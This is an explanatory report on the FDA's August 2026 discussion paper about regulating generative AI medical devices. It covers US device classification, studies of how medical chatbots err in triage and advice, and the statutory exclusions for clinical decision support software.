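# The FDA's August 2026 request for feedback on regulating generative AI medical devices

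## What the FDA asked and the device rules behind it

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, which range from tongue depressors to pacemakers and include a good deal of software. On 18 August 2026, it published a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce new content, such as text or images, by imitating patterns in their training data. The 30-page paper contains 26 numbered questions. The FDA invited device makers, clinicians, researchers, consumers and other interested people to answer them by 19 October 2026, under docket number FDA-2026-N-7874.

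### The paper and its questions

The Digital Health Center of Excellence, a unit of the FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health, produced *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. In its press release, the FDA wrote that such devices hold "transformative promise" but may bring risks that older software does not, and it tied the paper to the Trump administration's wish to speed new medical products to market. The stated goal, quoted in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, is a "nimble regulatory approach" that gives patients timely access to safe and effective devices.

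*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) sorts the 26 questions into five groups, which the table below follows. The question numbers come from *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (Innolitics, 2026), a detailed reading by a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, and *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), a letter to the docket from the country's main business federation.

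| Group | What the FDA wanted to know |
|---|---|
| Assessing risk | Whether to place each software function on a chart with two axes: what the function does and how independently, and how much harm follows if someone relies on a wrong output (questions 1 to 4, among others). Also how to treat tools for patients, who may be unable to check an answer, and conversations that slide from information into instruction. |
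| Evaluation before sale | Whether to assess a device somewhat as medicine assesses clinicians, with standard tests followed by a check under clinical conditions (7); what makes the tests valid (10); how to choose the clinical check (11) and how many cases it needs (12). |
| Monitoring after sale | Whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards (18); whether software can do part of the monitoring (20); which changes a maker may handle under its own quality procedures (22); how a maker can detect that a supplier has changed the underlying model (24). |
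| Filings by model developers | What would make it useful for a developer to give the FDA confidential information that device makers could then cite (25). |
| Agentic systems | Whether software that plans and carries out several steps, often by using other software tools, needs additional evaluation or oversight. |

Respondents could answer as few of these as they liked.

The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. Guidance is a document in which the agency explains how it currently interprets the law. It isn't binding, but companies plan around it, and the FDA usually publishes a draft for comment before the final version. The agency also says the paper does not propose or make a policy change, or state what evidence it will expect in future applications. The FDA leaves open whether it could adopt these ideas under its current legal powers or would need new ones from Congress,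 and lawyers have since begun to debate this. A company that built its whole testing program on the paper would therefore have no assurance that FDA reviewers would accept the results.

Industry lawyers differ on how much weight to give these disclaimers. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) advises companies that had concluded their tools fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction to reconsider, given the agency's "evolving position". Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) is more cautious. It reads the FDA's existing policy on software that helps clinicians make decisions as unchanged, although responses to the FDA's paper will probably help shape what the agency expects later. The disclaimers support the cautious reading. Companies may well want to review their positions,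 but nothing in the FDA's paper obliges them to.

### How the United States regulates devices

The FDA's questions assume the existing device rules, which Congress wrote for physical products and the agency later extended to software. The rules start from a product's purpose. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a device is roughly a product that its maker intends to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body, and that does not work mainly through chemical action or metabolism. A product's intended use is the medical purpose for which its maker offers it. The FDA determines that purpose from the label and advertising, and sometimes from the product's design.

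A single piece of software can do several things, and each one that meets the definition of a device is a device function. Suppose a hospital's app lets patients book appointments and also has a chat function, the chest-pain assistant, that tells them whether to seek emergency care for chest pain. Booking has no medical purpose, but the chest-pain assistant very probably does. If so, the device rules apply to the assistant but not to booking.

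The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers low-risk products such as tongue depressors. Their makers must follow general controls, which include registering with the FDA and reporting serious problems, but most of these products need no review before sale. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, for which the FDA can add special controls, which are requirements specific to one type of device, such as a performance test or a warning on the label. Class III covers devices that sustain life or could do serious harm, such as pacemakers, and new devices that the FDA has not yet placed in a lower class.

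Devices have three main routes to market. One is the 510(k), named after a section of the Act. The maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already lawfully on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness, and the maker must show that the new device performs as well as the predicate. The FDA then "clears" the device.

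A device with no predicate automatically falls into class III, even if its risk is modest. Through the De Novo route, its maker can ask the FDA to put the new type of device in class I or II instead. The maker has to show that general controls, alone or with special controls, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new category, and later makers can use the first device as their predicate in a 510(k). The special controls in such a category can be quite specific to software. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026), an automated digest of federal records, lists a final order that puts software for analyzing images from swallowed camera capsules in class II. Its special controls address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives. The FDA first applied that classification in December 2023 and took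 almost three years to write it into the regulations.

Premarket approval (PMA) is the route for class III devices. The maker must supply enough valid scientific evidence, normally including clinical studies, to give reasonable assurance that the device itself is safe and effective, and cannot rely on a comparison with another device. The FDA "approves" a PMA device and "grants" a De Novo request. People in the field use "authorized" for any of the three outcomes.

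Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA did not explain how a position on the discussion paper's two-axis chart relates to class I, II or III. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce fears that the chart could become a second classification system by default, and wants the FDA to use it only for managing risk and setting expectations about evidence.

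A device's class and route to market do not depend on whether it contains AI. In the paper, as quoted by Innolitics, the FDA repeats that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". The same AI model can therefore be part of both a regulated product and an unregulated one. The FDA does not regulate the use of a model to draft letters to insurers, because that is office work. In 2024 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative feature to its over-the-counter products that turns users' readings into wellness advice. According to MedTech Dive, the company held that the feature needed no submission to the FDA.

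### What sets generative AI apart

The FDA has authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. Most of the AI devices in use are in radiology. A typical one takes a defined input, such as a CT scan, and performs a defined task, such as outlining an organ, flagging a suspected bleed or estimating a risk. These models generally give the same result for the same scan, so makers can test them in a familiar way. They run the software on a representative set of scans for which experts have settled the right answer, then count the errors.

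Generative models work differently, according to the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing document for outside advisers. The model learns relationships between words, pixels or other small elements across an enormous body of data, and its output is a probabilistic prediction from those relationships. There is so much data that the developers typically cannot know everything in it, and material irrelevant to the medical question can influence the answer. In the 2026 paper, the FDA defines generative AI in nearly the same terms as in 2024. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes a definition of models that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" to generate synthetic content.

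Several practical differences follow, and the chest-pain assistant has all of them. Its inputs are open-ended, so the maker cannot list in advance what people will write. One patient types "pressure in my chest since dinner", and another describes the same symptom in three paragraphs that end with a question about a rash. Its outputs also vary. Two patients with the same complaint, or one patient who asks twice, may get different wording, which matters a great deal when the choice is between seeing a doctor this week and calling an ambulance. An answer may also be false but look authentic to the user, a risk the FDA names in the paper. The assistant also performs several subtasks in one conversation: it takes the history, assesses the urgency, explains its answer and responds to objections.

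The assistant's maker probably built it on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company developed and that many products share. The FDA noted in 2024 that foundation model developers do not generally intend their models as medical devices. The device maker adds its own parts, including prompts (standing instructions to the model), retrieval (fetching documents for the model to draw on), guardrails that block unwanted inputs or answers, and code that decides which part runs when. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) observes that a change in any of these can alter how the device behaves, and that the device maker may have little insight into how the foundation model's developer trained, tested or updated it.

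This causes two problems for the FDA. First, the usual method of testing fails because, as the agency concedes in the paper, the inputs and outputs a maker could realistically test may represent only a small fraction of what the device will encounter. Second, the system of classes and routes depends on intended use, and a tool that will discuss anything has no obvious limits to its use. In the 2024 briefing, the FDA admitted that it may struggle to classify a device or decide which requirements apply if the intended use is not well defined. The second problem seems deeper, since better tests would not solve it.

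Whether the FDA has authorized a generative AI device depends on what counts as one. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive after the paper came out that the agency had not authorized any. The consultancy Innolitics counts UpDoc, a product for following up with patients between visits that includes a large language model (a generative model for text). The FDA cleared UpDoc through a 510(k) on 23 December 2025. Innolitics says the product puts a conversational interface on top of a fixed protocol. Both statements may be true, because in 2024 the FDA reserved the term "GenAI-enabled device" for products in which generative methods are integral to the output or functionality, and officials may think the fixed protocol performs UpDoc's medical function.

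### The route to the paper

The FDA has consulted in this way before. In 2019 it published a discussion paper on devices that use machine learning, the broader family of techniques in which software learns from data. It followed with an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance documents years later. Covington notes that in 2020 the FDA authorized the first devices with a predetermined change control plan, a document that lets a maker carry out listed changes later without a new submission. Congress wrote such plans into law later, and guidance came after that, so for some years the agency made policy through decisions on individual products.

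That earlier work mostly concerned models that predict or classify. The FDA took up generative AI publicly on 20 and 21 November 2024, at the first meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts whose advice is not binding. The FDA had authorized nearly 1,000 AI devices by then, and MedTech Dive reported that none used generative AI. In the briefing document, the FDA asked the panel to consider the whole life of a product. The document covered how generative AI affects device classification and the FDA's digital health policies, what evidence makers should produce before sale, what new methods might produce it, and what evidence the agency would need once a device was in use.

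Nina Kottler of Radiology Partners, a large radiology practice, told the panel about a tool that reads a radiologist's findings and drafts the summary. The practice had radiologists review 3,000 reports. They found clinically significant errors in 4.8% of the drafts and in 1% of the versions that a radiologist had edited. This was one practice's evaluation of one tool, which the FDA did not regulate as a device, but it gave the panel a measured error rate when much of the discussion relied on anecdotes. Kottler concluded that the tool should not work autonomously. She also doubted that it was enough to tell radiologists to be careful on every exam in order to catch the one in twenty that goes wrong.

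The panel also could not assume that hospitals would catch what makers missed. Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, said he did not believe that any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical care. Keith Dreyer of Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, said that no two of its 2,000 scanners were the same, so even the older kind of AI, with a fixed algorithm, has to process data that its maker never tried. Generative AI makes this existing weakness worse.

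The panel's advice focused on transparency, fairness and error handling, according to MedTech Dive. Members agreed that it may be important for patients and clinicians to know when they are using a generative AI device. They recommended telling patients how the device contributed to their care and what information it used. Jessica Jackson, a member who runs a therapy organization, wanted equal performance across patient groups to be its own metric. Another member, Chevon Rariy, suggested that the FDA recommend a plan for monitoring bias without dictating its form, and expect each manufacturer to have a process for handling errors, including a clear way for patients and users to report them.

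Monitoring became one of the main subjects of the 2026 paper, and the FDA included performance across patient subgroups in what makers might test. But none of the five groups of questions is devoted to telling patients about AI.

After the meeting, stakeholders disagreed about how much had to change. Two months later, Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reported that AdvaMed, the device industry's main lobby group, thought the FDA's existing tools were sufficient both before and after sale, while the American College of Radiology thought the agency had to update its routes to market. The committee met again in November 2025 to discuss digital mental health devices, and experts there raised concerns about people who turn to unregulated chatbots for support. By then many in the industry expected draft guidance, but nine months later,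 as Covington remarks, the FDA issued another round of questions.

### The response and the next steps

The docket drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported on 3 November that respondents included patients, providers and device companies. The total shows wide interest but is a poor guide to where opinion lies, since a one-paragraph note from a patient and a long letter from a trade association each count once.

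In October, Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for how these devices perform, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two-axis chart in principle but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It also dislikes the term "competency", which it says suggests a general, human-like ability that no device has shown, and would rather see makers test devices on specific tasks.

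The department's spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper would "inform the development of future guidance". Each year, the FDA publishes a list of the guidance it plans. In *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*, the A-list holds documents that the device center intends to publish during the year, and the B-list holds those it will publish if resources permit. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that AI is among the priorities for fiscal 2027, which runs to the end of September 2027.

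An AI entry on such a list may not be about generative AI. For example, MedTech Dive reported that the fiscal 2026 B-list included a final version of broader guidance on AI-enabled device software. Covington estimates that formal policy on generative AI could be months or several years away if the FDA moves at the pace it kept after 2019.

Some companies are moving ahead with generative devices while the FDA decides how to evaluate them. The agency has given a handful of these tools "breakthrough" status, which brings closer contact with reviewers and faster handling but does not permit sale. Two of them, one from Aidoc and one from a subsidiary of Radiology Partners, interpret chest X-rays and draft the report. The FDA has also admitted generative devices to a pilot program called TEMPO, which exempts companies from the requirement for authorization before sale while they collect data from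 real use, so patients are already using a few of these devices under FDA supervision. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioral therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent.

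## How generative AI devices can fail

Many people already ask chatbots the questions that the chest-pain assistant would answer. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a 2026 poll by the health research group KFF in which 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a clinician. Most of the evidence on how generative AI fails in medicine comes from such general chatbots. A device with a narrower task and its own guardrails might do better, but its maker would have to show that.

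### Confabulation

A language model writes by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, and the process repeats. Nothing in this loop checks whether the finished sentence is true. The most likely continuation is usually correct if the training data cover the subject well, but if coverage is thin, the model can produce a false detail that has the right form, such as a dose in milligrams or the name of a trial. This is called a confabulation or hallucination. The FDA described it in 2024 as false content that a model generates to meet its programmed objective of fulfilling the user's prompt.

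Developers can train a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. But many scoring schemes have rewarded right answers and given nothing for "I don't know", which makes guessing the better strategy. A device maker therefore can't assume that a newer foundation model will confabulate less, because that depends partly on how the model's developer scored its answers.

Invented facts may not be the main danger in medical advice from generative AI. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that retrieve medical literature before answering. The study used 100 cases built from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions for benefit and harm, and an automated grader compared the AI advice with those ratings. Wu and colleagues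 later extended the study to 2026 models.

Following the advice to the letter could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a needed test or referral missing from the advice. The grader often counted a step as missing when the advice only implied it, so the rates may be somewhat high. The researchers also warn against reading them as injury rates in real care. The four retrieval tools had the lowest error rates, which suggests that what a maker builds around a model matters too.

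### Different answers to similar inputs

The software usually picks each token partly at random, favoring more likely tokens, because always picking the most likely one tends to produce stilted text. One different word early in an answer changes the probabilities of everything after it, so the same question can lead to two different answers. A manufacturer can reduce the randomness, but two patients who describe the same pain in different words may still get different answers because the model receives different inputs.

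A chatbot asked the same question twice usually gives the same advice in different words, which is harmless, but sometimes the advice itself changes. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (July 2026), Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing and lung disease, twice each in separate conversations. Respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. The clinical content was consistent between the two rounds for 94% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 85% with Grok 4.1. With Grok 4.1, the advice therefore changed between rounds on 23 of the 150 questions.

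Wu and colleagues tested how rewording a case affected performance, using ten specialist-approved variants of each case. The changes, such as an extra item of medical history, should not have altered the right advice, but every model performed worse. The scoring method caused part of the decline, because the researchers tracked the worst score among the versions of a case, which tends to drop as versions are added. The comparison between retrieval tools and general models is still fair, and the retrieval tools declined less.

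*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports that two participants sent a chatbot very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. One participant received the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

Details that should not matter can also change the answer. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the consumer health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 short patient cases and ran each in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, where two neighboring levels of urgency were both reasonable,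 having family or friends play down the symptoms raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%. Nearly all the changed recommendations stayed within the acceptable range, and the researchers found no significant effect in clear-cut cases.

Their finding about suicide is more worrying. One case was a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 versions that gave only his symptoms. When the researchers added normal lab results, which have no bearing on his risk of suicide, ChatGPT Health showed the banner in none of the 16.

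### Unclear limits of use

A foundation model has no built-in list of subjects it may discuss. The device maker sets limits with prompts and guardrails, which work only if the software detects that a request is out of bounds. A patient might ask the chest-pain assistant whether to skip tonight's blood thinner. The question is close enough to chest pain to pass a simple filter, and the model can answer it fluently even though the maker never tested it on medication advice. Overly tight limits are also dangerous, since an assistant limited strictly to chest pain could miss a heart attack in a patient who reports jaw pain.

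Software that analyzes images can also have abilities well beyond what its maker offers it for, and the user cannot tell which of them were tested. In 2024 the FDA gave the example of a model trained to identify tumor tissue in biopsy images. The model might work on several tissue types and several kinds of image, and the same foundation model could power a chatbot that discusses the pathology report.

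Users don't stay within stated limits either. Hua and colleagues cite a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft Copilot, a general assistant. Nearly one in five concerned a personal symptom or condition, and such questions were more common in the evening and at night. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that people use consumer health tools for triage despite disclaimers about diagnosis and treatment. Limits are harder to maintain in a long conversation because each question may be only a small step from the last. For the same reason, the FDA asks how a conversation's likely course should affect a function's risk rating.

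### From the test to real use

A device can do well in testing and worse in practice because the test did not resemble practice. It can also match its test results at launch and get worse later, which is called drift. DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) lists the causes of drift as changes in the patients, the data around the device and the underlying model. A device can drift even if its maker never changes it. If a hospital closes its walk-in clinic and nobody updates the documents the chest-pain assistant retrieves its advice from, the assistant will keep sending people there.

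There is little research on drift in generative devices. Xiao and colleagues left only a few days between their two rounds, which is too short to show a trend. There is much better evidence of a gap between performance in tests and in practice, the largest piece of which is a trial by Bean and colleagues at Oxford.

In the study, 1,298 adults in the UK each received up to two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. They had to choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

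When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time and chose the right level of care 56% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often and did significantly better at naming relevant conditions.

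The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important details, and the missing details came up later in only seven of those 16. In two of the 30, the model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the participant supplied more detail. Across all conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the time, but participants often left it out of their final answer. On average, a model offered 2.2 possible conditions, of which about a third were right, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

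Ordinary tests would not have predicted this. The models usually passed on licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, and in several comparisons they scored above 80% on the exam while real users scored below 20%. The researchers also tested simulated patients played by a language model. These did better than the human participants and their results varied less, but their scores only weakly predicted which scenarios people would get wrong.

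All three models date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether real users would benefit. Their trial remains good evidence that a model's score when tested alone is a poor predictor of how well people do when they use it, but regulators can't use the trial to estimate how large the gap between the two is today.

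### What the triage tests measure

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, advising care within 24 to 48 hours when the patient should have gone straight to an emergency department. This figure, which has had more attention than any other finding about the product, represents 33 errors in 64 responses. All 64 responses came from four cases covering two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The product made no such error in 128 responses to a separate set of textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis. It also advised 65% of patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, though it sent none of them to an emergency department.

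In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) doubted that the 52% reflected the models themselves, because the original test had required a single letter from A to D and forbidden clarifying questions. They ran the same 60 cases on six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and varied the wording of the cases and the form of the answers. The table shows the share of answers that recommended less than emergency care in the four emergency cases.

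| Wording of the case | Answer as a letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original, clinically precise | 17% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | 21% | 50% |

Every free-text answer counted as a "miss" on the rewritten cases recommended prompt care, usually the same day and often with instructions to go to an emergency department under certain conditions. The scale had no category for same-day care, so the graders recorded same-day answers as 24 to 48 hours. A physician reviewed 23 of the free-text answers, mostly difficult ones, and rated 20 as safe. The physician did not agree that the asthma cases clearly needed an emergency department.

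This is a strong objection to treating the 52% as a general failure rate. It is weaker evidence that the models are safe, because one physician reviewed a small sample and the researchers did not test ChatGPT Health itself. The newer models were also not clearly better overall. In the original format, they gave an acceptable answer in 82% of cases, compared with 80% for ChatGPT Health on the same cases.

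Tests that use single messages don't let the patient reply, as a real patient could. About 60% of the free-text answers made emergency care depend on something the model didn't know, such as a blood sugar reading. Hua and colleagues tried to measure whether models ask for missing facts before they advise. They gave 11 models patient details in stages and classified the response at each stage as asking for information or recommending self-care, a routine visit or urgent care. When the right step was to ask, the models did so only 33.5% of the time, even when told to be brief, safe and action-oriented.

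In one of the study's examples, a user wrote only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" ChatGPT-5.5 advised sitting down and sipping water, then gave a long list of symptoms that would justify calling 911, then possible causes, and only at the end asked the questions it needed answered. All of it was relevant, but a dizzy person might never reach the questions. One weakness of the study is that GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and also classified the answers, although people checked samples of its work. The study also gave the models the patient's accumulated statements without the models' own earlier replies, so it could not show whether models lose track of a long conversation.

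Errors in judging urgency were also common in the July 2026 test of respiratory questions. Of the 50 questions that called for emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* that OpenEvidence, a tool made for physicians, leaned toward caution. The results vary by product, so one product's results don't establish whether another is safe.

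### Another company's model

When the chest-pain assistant gives a bad answer, its maker may be unable to find out why. The fault could lie in the training data, which only the foundation model's developer has seen. If those data contained few accounts of heart attacks that begin with nausea and fatigue, the maker would discover the gap only if it thought to test for it. Hall Render notes that the foundation model can also determine when a product refuses to answer and how it formats its output. A change the developer makes for all its customers, such as a stricter policy on medical topics, could therefore alter the device even if its maker changes nothing.

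Xiao and colleagues ran into this problem when they used the public websites of the three chatbots. They could verify only the model name on the screen. The exact version, the standing instructions and the safety settings were hidden and could change without notice. When a chatbot's second answer differed from its first, the researchers could not tell whether the cause was chance or an update. A device maker with a contract can get more information, but how much depends on the developer.

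### Why people miss the errors

In most human writing, fluency and precise detail are some evidence that the author knows the subject. A language model produces both by the same process whether or not the content is right, so a reader who relies on them will trust wrong answers as much as correct ones. One participant in the Oxford trial explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Omissions are even harder to notice. A doctor may question an unfamiliar dose, but nothing on the screen shows that a needed referral is missing.

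Automation bias, undue trust in a machine's output, makes this worse. People may follow wrong advice or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. The bias is partly a reasonable response to experience. If a tool is wrong once in 20 answers, checking finds an error fairly often. If it is wrong once in 500, 499 of every 500 checks will find nothing, and a busy clinician may stop checking properly long before the wrong answer appears. Wu and colleagues make this argument when they warn that more capable systems can increase the risk that errors reach patients. Human review catches errors, but not all of them. At the radiology practice that told the FDA's advisers about its drafting tool, about a fifth of the significant errors remained after editing.

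The strength of automation bias with current generative tools is less certain. Wu and colleagues ran a randomized trial in which 101 US physicians wrote plans for six cases each, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The physicians often left out good suggestions that the AI had made, and those who used it exchanged fewer than two messages per case on average. The Oxford participants also ignored correct suggestions. Neither trial deliberately included wrong advice to see who would follow it, so neither measured automation bias directly. Both instead found that people made too little use of good advice. A person can both follow wrong advice and ignore good advice, and a remedy for one mistake, such as telling people to be skeptical, may worsen the other.

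Patients are more vulnerable to wrong answers than clinicians because they usually lack the knowledge to check them. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite earlier evidence that patients act on a model's medical advice regardless of its quality. The Oxford participants did not consistently follow such advice, but they were working through a written scenario for a small payment, and someone frightened by real chest pain may behave differently.

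### Benefits and the alternatives

The same studies contain evidence of benefit, most clearly for physicians. In the trial by Wu and colleagues, plans scored higher in both groups of cases where doctors could use AI than in cases where they could not. But in an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, described in *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024), access to a language model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians. A better model may partly explain the newer result, but the two trials also set different tasks. In both trials, the models alone did better than the doctors who had access to them.

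Newer models may also avoid some errors of older ones. Wu and colleagues show how two models answered a question about a cancer patient who had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy infusion and wanted to continue treatment. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, suggested a cautious second attempt. The more recent GPT-5.5 advised pausing the drug and referring the patient urgently to an allergist. One example can't establish a trend, and the graders found severe errors in every system's advice.

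Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser who always recommended doing nothing, and found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than for any of the models. Doing better than this adviser is a low standard, since a patient whose doctor has already written to a specialist will normally get some care. The comparison is more relevant where patients wait months to see that specialist.

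For patients acting alone, the evidence of benefit is much weaker. People in the Oxford control group often chose the wrong level of care, and those using chatbots did no better. A tool that adds confident errors without helping people make better decisions would be hard to justify as a medical device. None of these studies compared a chatbot with a telephone line staffed by nurses, which is what something like the chest-pain assistant would replace for many patients. When or where no such line is available, the fair comparison would be with a search engine.

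## Deciding whether a function is a medical device

Before a developer can work out how the FDA would evaluate a generative product, it has to know whether the device rules apply, because the risk grid in the FDA's discussion paper covers only functions that are devices. In a passage of the paper that Covington quotes, the FDA acknowledged that some or all of the generative functions now used in healthcare "may not be functions that are the focus of FDA's device regulatory oversight", but it didn't say which.

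A function can go unregulated in two ways. It may fall outside the legal definition of a device, or it may be a device on which the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules, a policy called enforcement discretion. The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019) sets out this approach for low-risk software. The distinction may matter to a company because the FDA can withdraw its discretion by revising a guidance document, while Congress sets the definition.

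### What Congress excluded

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section excludes five kinds of software function from the definition of a device.

| Paragraph of 520(o)(1) | Excluded function | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| (A) | Administrative support for a healthcare facility, such as billing and scheduling | Covers office work only |
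| (B) | Encouraging a healthy lifestyle | Must be unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating disease |
| (C) | Keeping electronic patient records | Must not analyze the records for diagnosis or treatment |
| (D) | Transferring, storing, converting or displaying test results and device data | Must not interpret or analyze the data |
| (E) | Decision support for health professionals | Must meet four criteria |

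The limit in paragraph (D) is a problem for generative AI. The Digital Medicine Society, a professional body, notes that functions involving analysis, alarms or active patient monitoring remain under FDA oversight. A language model's summary of ten years of lab results necessarily omits some results, so its maker would struggle to argue that the model only displays them. If the summary goes to a clinician, the maker would have a stronger case under paragraph (E).

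Congress also allowed the FDA, after notice and public comment, to regulate an excluded decision support function as a device if the agency finds that the function is reasonably likely to cause serious harm to health.

### The four criteria for decision support

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets paragraph (E). A function must meet all four criteria to qualify for this exclusion.

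Criterion 1 concerns the software's inputs. The function must not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiograph. The FDA takes "pattern" to mean repeated or sequential measurements. One glucose result from a laboratory is ordinary medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The agency acknowledges a continuum between the two.

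Criterion 2 requires the function to work with medical information. This can be patient information that clinicians discuss with each other or with patients, or published sources such as clinical guidelines. The FDA expects published sources to be verified, supported by evidence and free of material omissions. A product that retrieves named guidelines can point to such sources, but one that answers only from a foundation model's training data would have more trouble doing so, since nobody can list everything in those data.

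Criterion 3 requires the function to support a health professional's judgment without replacing or directing it. A list of treatment options qualifies, even if it is ranked, but a specific diagnosis or instruction does not. Software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers also fails the criterion. The FDA writes that such software meets the definition of a device, although some of it may still benefit from enforcement discretion under other policies. The chest-pain assistant fails this criterion because it advises patients.

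Criterion 4 is the hardest to apply to a language model. It requires that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that makers disclose the inputs, explain in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, and show what information about the individual patient is missing or uncertain. In the FDA's example, a tool trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It counts as a device because its maker doesn't adequately disclose which inputs the tool considers, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables drove the recommendation.

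A language model can generate a reason for any recommendation, but that reason may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Links to sources are more useful because a doctor can read the guideline and disagree with the recommendation. But checking the sources for the model's output may not reveal a referral it left out, and omissions made up most of the severe errors in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

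Software that supports urgent decisions fails criterion 4 even if it explains its recommendations well, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the explanation. The FDA adds that automation bias increases under time pressure. The chest-pain assistant would therefore still be a device if the hospital gave it to nurses instead of patients.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued new guidance on decision support and on general wellness products on 6 January 2026, then replaced the decision support document on 29 January. The previous decision support guidance dated from 2022. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had imposed conditions with no basis in the statute.

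Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said the revisions would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Yet Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, found no specific mention of AI in either document. The 29 January version refers to AI in passing, as one of the methods a maker might describe to users. Gonzalez and Newberger also thought it unusual for the FDA to make changes of this size without asking for public comment.

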